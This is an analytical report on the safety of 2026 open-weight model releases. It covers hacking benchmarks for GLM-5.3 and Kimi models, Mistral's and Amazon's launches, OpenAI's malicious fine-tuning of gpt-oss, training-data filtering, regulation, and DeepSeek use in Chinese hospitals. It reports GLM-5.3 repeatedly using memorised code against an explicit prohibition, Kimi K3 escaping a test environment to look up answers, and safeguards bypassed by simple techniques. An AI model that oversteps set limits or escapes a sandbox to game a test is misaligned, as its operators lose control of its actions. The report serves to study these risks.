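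Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. One success is too few for a reliable estimate, but an attacker with a downloaded copy can keep trying. If the true success rate were 10%, twenty attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. UK AISI and CAISI point out that real networks would be harder to attack. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a route its builders had deliberately left open. The model also started with a foothold inside the network.

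Moonshot kept to its schedule and published the weights under a licence that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes as restrictive. The test could have informed the decision to publish, but there is no public sign that Moonshot had made the release depend on the result. The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting any of the attacks, which gave some reason to wait longer. UK AISI warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

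Zhipu had already announced a model that could achieve code execution when *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August newsletter article, cited Kimi K3's failure to do so as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat". Some other commentators also found Kimi K3's result reassuring.

### Why Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected".

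Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Zhipu had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the gains were only partly a surprise. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, it scored 84.5%, up from GLM-5.2's 77.2% and the highest in Zhipu's comparison. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks improved more than Zhipu had planned. Its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit tasks, it solved 130 within a six-hour limit, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

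Zhipu made all of these gains by training GLM-5.2 further, without building a new base model. A safety test of published weights therefore goes out of date quickly. It covers only the version tested, and a few months of extra training, by the developer or someone else with enough money, may make the same underlying model much more capable.

During the delay, only selected security partners had access to GLM-5.3. Zhipu's testers included Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Zhipu also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights. *China's Z.ai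 Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher calling this evidence that Chinese risk management is becoming more sophisticated. If the researcher is right, Moonshot had not publicly cited safety as the reason for Kimi K3's gap in July.

Zhipu published the weights on 28 August under a new licence, which *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes in detail. It is close to the MIT licence but adds one condition. A company that sells access to AI models and has revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months, counting its affiliates, must pass a security review by Zhipu before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Zhipu decides what the review covers. The condition affects a few large cloud companies, which already employ large security teams, but does not restrict anonymous users who run the model on rented servers. It also gives Zhipu some leverage over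 companies that might otherwise sell its model without paying it.

The trained refusals are the only protection Zhipu added that comes with the downloaded weights. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved, and the model card lists results from 16 tests of ability but none from tests of safeguards. Later tests by others suggest that the refusals did little. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular ran the official weights on 13 attack scenarios and got no refusals. The delay probably did more good by giving security firms two weeks to look for flaws before attackers had the same tool.

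### How capable GLM-5.3 is

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months.

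Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3, but its first run understated the model's ability to write exploits. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute checked the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never sent an exploit to the scoring tool. After the testers changed three settings that controlled how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives both sets of results.

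Scores from different testers agree fairly well once the setup works:

| ExploitBench test, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | A closed model in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | 21.4% | – | – | Claude Mythos Preview, 57.2% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24% | 32% | – | – |
| Zhipu, August | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 76.5% |
| CAISI, September | – | – | About 61% | – |
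| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | 21.0% | – | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8, 32.6% |

CAISI's September figure is higher partly because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed one. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of attack on eight of the 41 tasks and achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of those eight. Opus 4.8 reached the most serious level on one task and GLM-5.2 on none. At the start of October, four weeks before these results appeared, the institute had concluded that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent.

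None of this proves that GLM-5.3 can break into an ordinary person's browser. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the test runs V8 without the other protections that surround it in Chrome. The flaws were also already public, so the model may have seen descriptions of them in training. Irregular found a related problem when it hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs its reviewers examined, the model had drawn on a memorised version of the code, which means that such tests can overstate a model's skill at finding new flaws. In a separate test, Irregular forbade the model from using memorised code, but it repeatedly did so anyway. That should worry companies that give GLM-5.3 access to their systems, because they need it to stay within the limits they set.

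The objection about memorised code applies less to longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while GLM-5.2 had completed none in June. GLM-5.3 moved between several machines in a simulated network and repaired its own tools when they failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test, according to AsiaOne.

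The model is cheap to use. The Japanese institute spent about $679 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks, or less than $17 a task. Running it privately is harder, because even the most heavily compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, and a desktop computer costing about €10,000 can barely hold a moderately compressed one. Cornelißen therefore argues that the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest, since anyone who can afford such hardware could already pay $20 for access to a closed model. This argument is right about cost but overlooks the value to a criminal of a model whose provider cannot see the work or close the account, although Cornelißen acknowledges that no provider can block a private copy.

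### Critics with something to sell

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, a competitor, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned three days after the launch that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

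OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models that lose customers to cheaper open ones, so they would gain from rules against releasing weights. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's main complaint about open weights used to be intellectual property theft and is now safety. OpenAI's warning came a few weeks after its own test agents broke into Hugging Face. Zhipu has an interest too, since a high hacking score helps it market the model to security companies. CAISI is part of the US government, which sees China as a rival.

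Japan's institute, Irregular and Zhipu itself all found a large jump in ability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, so the claims about ability do not depend on any one of them. Support for the claim about weak safeguards is less direct. Only Anthropic reported the figures of 64% to 100%, though Irregular's finding that the model refused nothing supports them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing training data

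Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October. It removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the environments in which the model learns by trial and error, while keeping general programming skills. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

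To measure the effect, Moonshot trained a similar version without the cuts and gave both its in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's exploit test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
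| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Its score still rose 47.7 points over Kimi K3's, compared with the 57.2 points it would have gained without the cuts, so Moonshot removed about a sixth of the gain in hacking ability and released the rest. General programming skill probably accounts for much of what remained, since finding a flaw in software requires understanding how it works. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so the cuts do not seem to have hurt Moonshot much in the market where it mainly competes.

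Removing data before training still has an advantage over Zhipu's request screening, because knowledge a model never learned is missing from every copy. Other developers have gone further in researching how well this filtering holds up against additional training.

### Whether open models help defenders more

Developers of open models argue that the same skills protect people. Zhipu reported that its tests of GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) lists 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, but Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high. The flaws include some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. Zhipu also launched a scanning service, OpenVuln, and offered free scans to volunteers who maintain open-source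 software.

Hugging Face needed a model to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Guardrails stopped the American models it tried from helping, so it used GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that this was overstated, according to The Next Web. Papadatos thinks developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders do. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital takes longer. The speed of repair is a weakness in Delangue's argument, because a flaw that an AI model finds stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and every affected organisation installs it. Zhipu's count of flaws found does not measure how many organisations have installed fixes.

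The disagreement is partly about whether defenders need the weights or only access to a capable model. Zhipu's partners were finding flaws before the weights were public. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview without releasing it publicly, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Large organisations and well-known projects can therefore get most of the benefit through restricted access.

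Open weights matter more to people whom no American company would select. Moonshot makes this argument for older software that gets little attention, and Hugging Face's experience shows that even a prominent company can find closed models unusable in an emergency. However, many small organisations could not run a model this large themselves and would have to rent it from a hosting company, which could screen requests as a closed developer does.

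Evidence of harm is as incomplete as evidence of benefit. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. 日本時事新聞 mentions attackers who installed open-weight models on cloud servers they had taken over. Neither report names any of these four models. Developers receive no reports from private copies of their models, so the lack of a known attack using GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that none has occurred.

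### What Chinese rules cover

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, says China's AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic hacking or biological misuse, according to The Next Web. Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. Zhipu's two-week delay appears to have been its own decision.

In mid-October, China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to discover flaws. The draft was open for public comment when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week later. The effect on open-weight models depends on whether officials would treat publishing weights as an export. If they did, the developer of a model like GLM-5.3 might need permission to post it on an American website. Otherwise, the controls would restrict paid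 tools but not a free model with the same abilities.

American rules have a similar gap. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models reportedly does not cover open ones.

### Competition, caution and rising skill

Safety practice improved over these four months. Zhipu published no safety results in June but delayed a release in August, and Moonshot accepted a lower score on its exploit test in October. But the models' hacking ability rose much faster. Even after the safety measures, each company's second model was far more capable than its first, so anyone downloading the latest weights got a more dangerous tool than before.

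Competition seems to have influenced what the companies trained their models to do, but it is less clear that it led them to skip tests. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, compared its scores with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and launched a security product alongside it. This was a reasonable way to win customers, but the training also gave the model attack skills, which the company says developed faster than it had expected.

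Competitive pressure may also explain why the delays were so short. A developer that wants others to build on its weights has an incentive to release early, as Choi and colleagues described. Two weeks is less time than CAISI needed to evaluate either GLM model after its release. The joint test of Kimi K3 took at most a week, but it was preliminary and based its estimate of overall hacking ability on a single benchmark. A six-week delay would have allowed time for a full outside evaluation and some fixes in response.

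Moonshot's restraint came ten weeks after Zhipu's, which fits the idea that companies can slow down together when they can see each other doing it. Moonshot may also have had other reasons. Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up answers, the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned American chips, and Beijing had just proposed its export controls. Without internal records, nobody can say how much each of these mattered.

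Moonshot's stated limit also depends on its rivals. Constantin takes it to mean that the company will not exceed what freely available models can already do. According to Moonshot, the released Kimi K3.1 Pro stays below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but the version without the cuts would have surpassed it. If DeepSeek or Zhipu publishes a stronger model, Moonshot can raise its own to the same level and remain within the limit.

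## Open weights from OpenAI, Mistral and Amazon

OpenAI, Mistral and Amazon have also published the weights of strong models, but they prepared for release differently. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how outsiders could change the model by retraining it. Mistral opened Large 4 to testers for about three weeks in October 2026 before publishing the weights. Amazon announced Ergo and published its weights on the same day, 1 December 2026.

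### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

Developers of open models have often reported how many unsafe requests a model refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that this describes only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. They therefore retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, a method they call malicious fine-tuning, and measured the result.

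OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and computing time worth at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and separately in hacking, with 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small practice system to find hidden text. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

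Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, and three open models: DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could, for example, meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
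|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
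| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

Retraining improved gpt-oss much more in biology than in hacking. Part of the biology gain came from ending its refusals, and it still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In the hacking tests, the model had never refused, even before retraining. It mostly failed because of problems such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system.

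The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio worked with OpenAI on the four outside biology tests, and its updated virology test replaced an older version OpenAI had been using. The AI evaluator METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang also commented on the work. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

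The researchers admit that they could have missed some of the model's potential because their training sets were small and their tools simple. Their finding also may not apply to later models. If gpt-oss hacked poorly because it lacked general skill at long tasks, a later model with more of that skill could be dangerous without any special training in hacking.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

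Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Wallace and colleagues judged it small for gpt-oss because another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. They gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do little to intervene once the weights are public.

How much risk gpt-oss adds depends on what counts as already available. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get from the public version with jailbreaks. If the public version is harder to misuse than that, gpt-oss adds more risk than the comparison suggests. The comparison with open models overstates the added risk, because the researchers retrained their own model but not rivals such as DeepSeek or Qwen, and so probably underestimated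 what an attacker could already do with those.

Test scores also don't measure price and convenience. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model could add risk by being easier to run or retrain than others with the same scores. Companies competing on breadth try to improve these qualities.

A more basic objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers each publish a model 3 points more dangerous than the last on a 100-point scale. Each can truthfully say it added little, but together they have added 30 points. Something similar happened in larger steps in 2026, when the best ExploitBench score among the Chinese models more than doubled between June and August. A company that matched GLM-5.3 in September could say that it had added no danger.

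Wallace and colleagues raise this objection and reply that developers should also consider absolute risk, so that open models do not reach a dangerous level through a series of small steps. By their measurements, gpt-oss met both criteria, since it was close to existing open models and below High. A fixed ceiling like this stops the gradual rise, provided that every leading developer respects it.

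Once a rival has published an equally capable model, a developer usually achieves little by withholding its own. But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one sets the limit on what all of them release. Moonshot's promise not to go beyond what is already freely available could have this effect. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common industry standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company can publish, after very little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

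### Mistral Large 4

Mistral launched Large 4 as a public preview on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. Mistral said that in the interim, cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities would look for weaknesses, using a version with less moderation and stronger hacking abilities. This was a sensible way to test an open model, because anyone with the weights can remove the moderation too. It also looks like progress, since in 2025 Özcan and colleagues described Mistral's published safety framework as covering only the filtering of users' inputs, with no tests of dangerous capabilities.

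Another purpose of the preview was to give Mistral time to continue training, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the extra three weeks raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested the model in early October therefore tested a weaker version than the one Mistral published. OpenAI also tested an unfinished version of gpt-oss, but said the final model had similar capabilities.

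When it released the weights, Mistral reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests from three public test sets, the highest rate among the open models it compared. Kimi K3 refused 94% and GLM-5.3 refused 87%. Those two scores are a reason to doubt the test, because both models had complied with attack tasks that outside testers set them. Like GLM-5.2, they seem to refuse openly malicious requests but accept technical ones. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) adds that none of Mistral's refusal figures measure how easily a user could train the refusals away, which OpenAI had measured for gpt-oss.

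Mistral also advertises how little the model refuses. In one test, a model has to reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. Mistral argues that defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that a refusal during an attack is itself a security risk. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare fear losing access to closed models. This had happened in June, when an American export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks.

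Competition directly affects safeguards in this case, because a model that refuses fewer security tasks attracts customers whose requests closed models have refused. But it also performs those tasks for attackers. The developer of a closed model can ease this conflict by checking who a customer is and relaxing the filters for that customer alone. Mistral can do this on its own servers, but everyone who downloads the weights gets the same model.

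Maier reports that Mistral noticed some misuse for hacking in the traffic on its service and was adjusting the guardrails in response. Mistral can't see how people use downloaded copies.

By the test for corner-cutting, Mistral did not skip outside testing, and it delayed releasing the weights while the testing went on. Its conduct was weaker in that it kept training the model during the tests. Competition with Chinese developers could plausibly explain this, since Mistral used the extra training to claim the lead among open models in coding. But a company without rivals might also have kept improving its model until release.

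### Amazon Ergo

Amazon (2026) promoted Ergo, its model for programming and office tasks, largely on speed and price. On Amazon's own coding tasks, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon also reported results from seven coding tests and ranked Ergo first among American open models on all of them. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Ergo scored 38 points on a broader independent index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

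Amazon presented Ergo as a product, with comparisons of ability, cost and speed. Those comparisons do not show how the model responds to malicious requests or what an attacker could retrain it to do. A launch announcement is also a poor guide to a company's internal testing, so it is fairer to treat Ergo's testing as unknown than to conclude that Amazon skipped a safety step.

Ergo's coding scores don't establish whether it gives attackers anything new. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public and beat Ergo on several coding tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scored 63.3% to Ergo's 46.2%. But Moonshot had cut hacking material from Kimi's training, so Ergo could still be better at hacking.

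Even the coding comparisons depend on who runs them. Amazon measured Mistral's Large 4 at 30.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about 11 points below Mistral's own figure. A difference that large could determine whether a new model appears to exceed the existing baseline.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Because outsiders can remove trained refusals so easily, some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights altogether. The main study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter first ran a search for suspicious terms that took little compute, then checked the flagged documents more closely.

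O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models resisted this substantially, and more than ten times better than models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Filtering has a large gap, however, because a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. The models tested were also small by 2026 standards, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, not whether anyone could carry out an attack with the model's help.

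OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biological material from the training data and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, after training both to stop refusing. The two models scored about equally well on biology. This is consistent with the findings of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove the dangerous material entirely, because a model can learn a lot from the half that remains. Wallace and colleagues also saw a possible benefit, since an attacker might gain little by adding the missing data back.

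OpenAI's hypothetical attacker also gave the model a web browser, which is one way a filtered model can find the information it lacks. Filtering should therefore work best against people who download a model and use it unchanged, and worst against a skilled group with its own documents. Filtering also seems harder to apply to hacking, since Moonshot's cuts had a modest effect.

Filtering may also help against accidents. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes, sometimes without standard tests detecting the change. An integrator that retrains an open model to answer customers' questions could accidentally remove some of its refusals, but would be much less likely to give it biological knowledge it had never learned.

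### Which Western rules apply

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with lighter ones for open-source releases. Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency commitments do not apply to models under a free and open-source licence that meets the Act's conditions, but the copyright commitments apply to every provider. The transparency exemption ends when a model is powerful enough to count as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission says the final code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of these most advanced models, whether or not they publish the weights.

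The exemption therefore spares some open developers paperwork, but developers of the most capable open models still have safety duties. It may not cover Large 4 or Ergo anyway. Maier says Mistral's licence requires a separate agreement for any company that wants to sell access to Large 4, and Cornelißen notes that Ergo's licence is not open source.

A model is usually classed as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Franzen puts the training time at roughly two months. To reach 10^25 operations in 60 days, each chip would have to average about 500 trillion operations a second, around a fifth of its theoretical maximum at the precision often used for training. Chips commonly reach that rate in large training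 runs, so Large 4 is probably near or above the threshold.

Developers cannot monitor downloaded copies, so the EU code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to integrators, according to Özcan and colleagues. A threshold based on computing power can also miss smaller models as training methods improve. Wallace and colleagues expect even small open models could eventually reach OpenAI's High level.

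American rules depend more on the size of the company. The main duties in California's and New York's frontier AI laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the European threshold and probably well above what Mistral used for Large 4. OpenAI and Amazon easily exceed the revenue threshold, but a small laboratory could fall below it even if millions of people used its model, because free downloads bring in no revenue. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly exclude open models, so they would not have covered Ergo.

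## DeepSeek and OpenClaw in Chinese hospitals and offices

A developer's safety work on an open model mostly ends when it publishes the weights. After that, safety depends heavily on the integrator, the organisation that builds the model into its own work. Chinese hospitals and government offices began installing DeepSeek's models in February 2025. A year later, companies, local officials and ordinary users rushed to install OpenClaw, an open-source agent that operates a person's computer. Both are free to download, and people installed them faster than anyone could check them.

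### How hospitals used DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals for announcements that they had installed a DeepSeek model. The first announcement was dated 10 February. Within a month, 33 of the hospitals had announced 37 installations, and by late June, 48 had announced 58 installations.

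Counts that include other hospitals are higher. Researchers writing in the American medical journal JAMA counted at least 300 Chinese hospitals using DeepSeek by early March, according to The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025). Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, count more than 830 by June, including 445 tertiary hospitals, the highest tier in China's system. Their count relies mainly on hospitals' own news, and a hospital can announce an installation that its doctors hardly use. The newsletter ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* disputes press accounts that adoption was fast and widespread.

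Hospitals installed the models for clinical work as well as paperwork. Of the 58 installations that Jiang and colleagues found, 35 were meant to help with diagnosis, 29 with clinical records, 28 with appointments and 23 with recommending treatments or drugs, and many had more than one of these uses. In 41 cases the hospital named no medical specialty, which makes testing harder because a general assistant could be asked about almost any disease.

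### Little testing before use

Only 21 of the 58 announcements mentioned any assessment before the hospital started using the model. Thirteen gave results, and five named a risk and a way to deal with it. None explained which cases the hospital had used or how it had calculated the scores.

Jiang and colleagues compared the hospitals' figures with those in published research on DeepSeek:

| Task | Accuracy reported by hospitals | Accuracy in published studies |
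|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, checked against a known answer | 90–100%, method not given | 62–89% |
| Diagnosis, judged by clinicians | – | 76–93% |
| Recommending treatment or drugs | 85–95%, method not given | 64–87% |

The hospitals' scores could be accurate. A hospital may have adapted the model to one department's work and tested it on the kind of cases that department sees. But it may also have picked easy cases, and nobody outside the hospital can tell without seeing its methods.

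The 27 published studies were a weak substitute for local testing. Half used 21 cases or fewer, most of the cases were simulated, and none examined a model that one of these hospitals had installed. Only two studies appeared before April, and by then well over half of the installations were already in place.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital might have tested its model carefully without publishing the results, but they think most hospitals cannot have made a full assessment in the few weeks between DeepSeek's release and their own installation. Limited testing is also common outside China. An earlier review they cite covered 519 studies of language models in health care and found that only 5% used data from real patients.

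### The JAMA warning and the rules on prescriptions

The JAMA article, published in spring 2025, asked in its title whether hospitals had moved "too fast, too soon". It warned about privacy and about "plausible but factually incorrect outputs", which could cause serious harm if doctors relied on them too heavily. Such errors are more dangerous than obvious nonsense because a busy doctor is much more likely to accept a wrong drug recommendation when it comes with a sensible-sounding explanation.

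The medical insurance bureau of Hunan province had already banned automatic prescriptions by AI in a February 2025 notice to pharmacies. Wang and Zhou point out that national rules for online medicine had banned them since 2022. Under these rules, the doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription. This keeps a person in charge but does little to prevent overreliance, since a doctor may still ask DeepSeek which drug to use, agree with the answer and sign the prescription.

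On 29 March 2025, legal and ethics experts from two professional societies published a consensus on how medical institutions should deploy DeepSeek. It asks hospitals to assess before deployment whether the model meets a clinical need, whether their data and equipment are good enough, and whether the project raises legal or ethical problems. The consensus is voluntary, and most of the leading hospitals in the survey had installed their models before it came out.

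China also requires makers of medical devices to register them, but the rules don't clearly cover general language models. AI software usually counts as a device if it processes data from medical equipment, such as scans, for a medical purpose. Software that works from a patient's description of symptoms, or from the written conclusions of a report, generally does not. Wang and Zhou argue that a product containing DeepSeek should fall under the device rules if it processes medical data and doctors mainly rely on its recommendations. A hospital can probably avoid those rules by describing the model as a source of advice, even if its doctors come to depend on it.

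In November 2025, Wang and Zhou still described Chinese supervision of medical AI as exploratory. Jiang and colleagues wanted regulators to extend their duties from the companies that supply models to the hospitals that use them, and to require independent checks of what hospitals report.

### What happened to patients

The largest reported benefit is in staff time. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a comment article by Chen and Miao, describes a 40-fold increase in the efficiency of patient follow-up. Such a gain could free many hours for other work, but the article is not a trial, and the figure does not measure whether patients recovered better. Jiang and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that the effect on patients still needed study.

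Evidence of harm is also weak. Wang and Zhou searched China's public database of court judgments and found no liability dispute caused by medical AI software. Several alarming stories turned out to be rumours. One described a misdiagnosis trial that never took place, complete with a date, a Beijing court and a claim for 3 million yuan.

The lack of court cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a patient who receives a wrong diagnosis may never learn that the doctor consulted a model.

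If a case did reach court, Wang and Zhou expect the hospital and the doctor to be held liable more often than DeepSeek, because Chinese rules treat AI as an aid and leave the final diagnosis to the doctor. Doctors therefore have a reason to check each of the model's suggestions, but few individual doctors have the time or data to test the model on hundreds of cases.

### DeepSeek in government offices

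Local governments used DeepSeek to draft documents, analyse data, answer questions from the public and draw up policies, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*. In February 2025 the security company Qi An Xin (2025) reported that more than 20 companies owned by the central government had also connected to DeepSeek's models. It said that installing a large model had become a measure of whether organisations were carrying out the government's AI Plus policy. It also said that the usual checks before launch barely existed, though it sells such checks and so had a reason to stress their absence.

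An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia, in an article republished by KrASIA, that her government had pushed DeepSeek frantically in 2025. By March 2026 it mostly used Doubao, a rival model from ByteDance, and "talk of DeepSeek has quietly died down". An old installation can become a safety problem if it keeps running after the people who set it up have stopped maintaining it.

### OpenClaw and the subsidy race

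Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer whom OpenAI has since hired, created OpenClaw. It connects a language model to the files, programs and accounts on a computer, so that the model can carry out tasks while the user is away. KrASIA's article describes a content director at a Chinese technology company who asked it on his way home to find ways to earn money from writing on WeChat. By the time he arrived, it had produced a ten-page manual.

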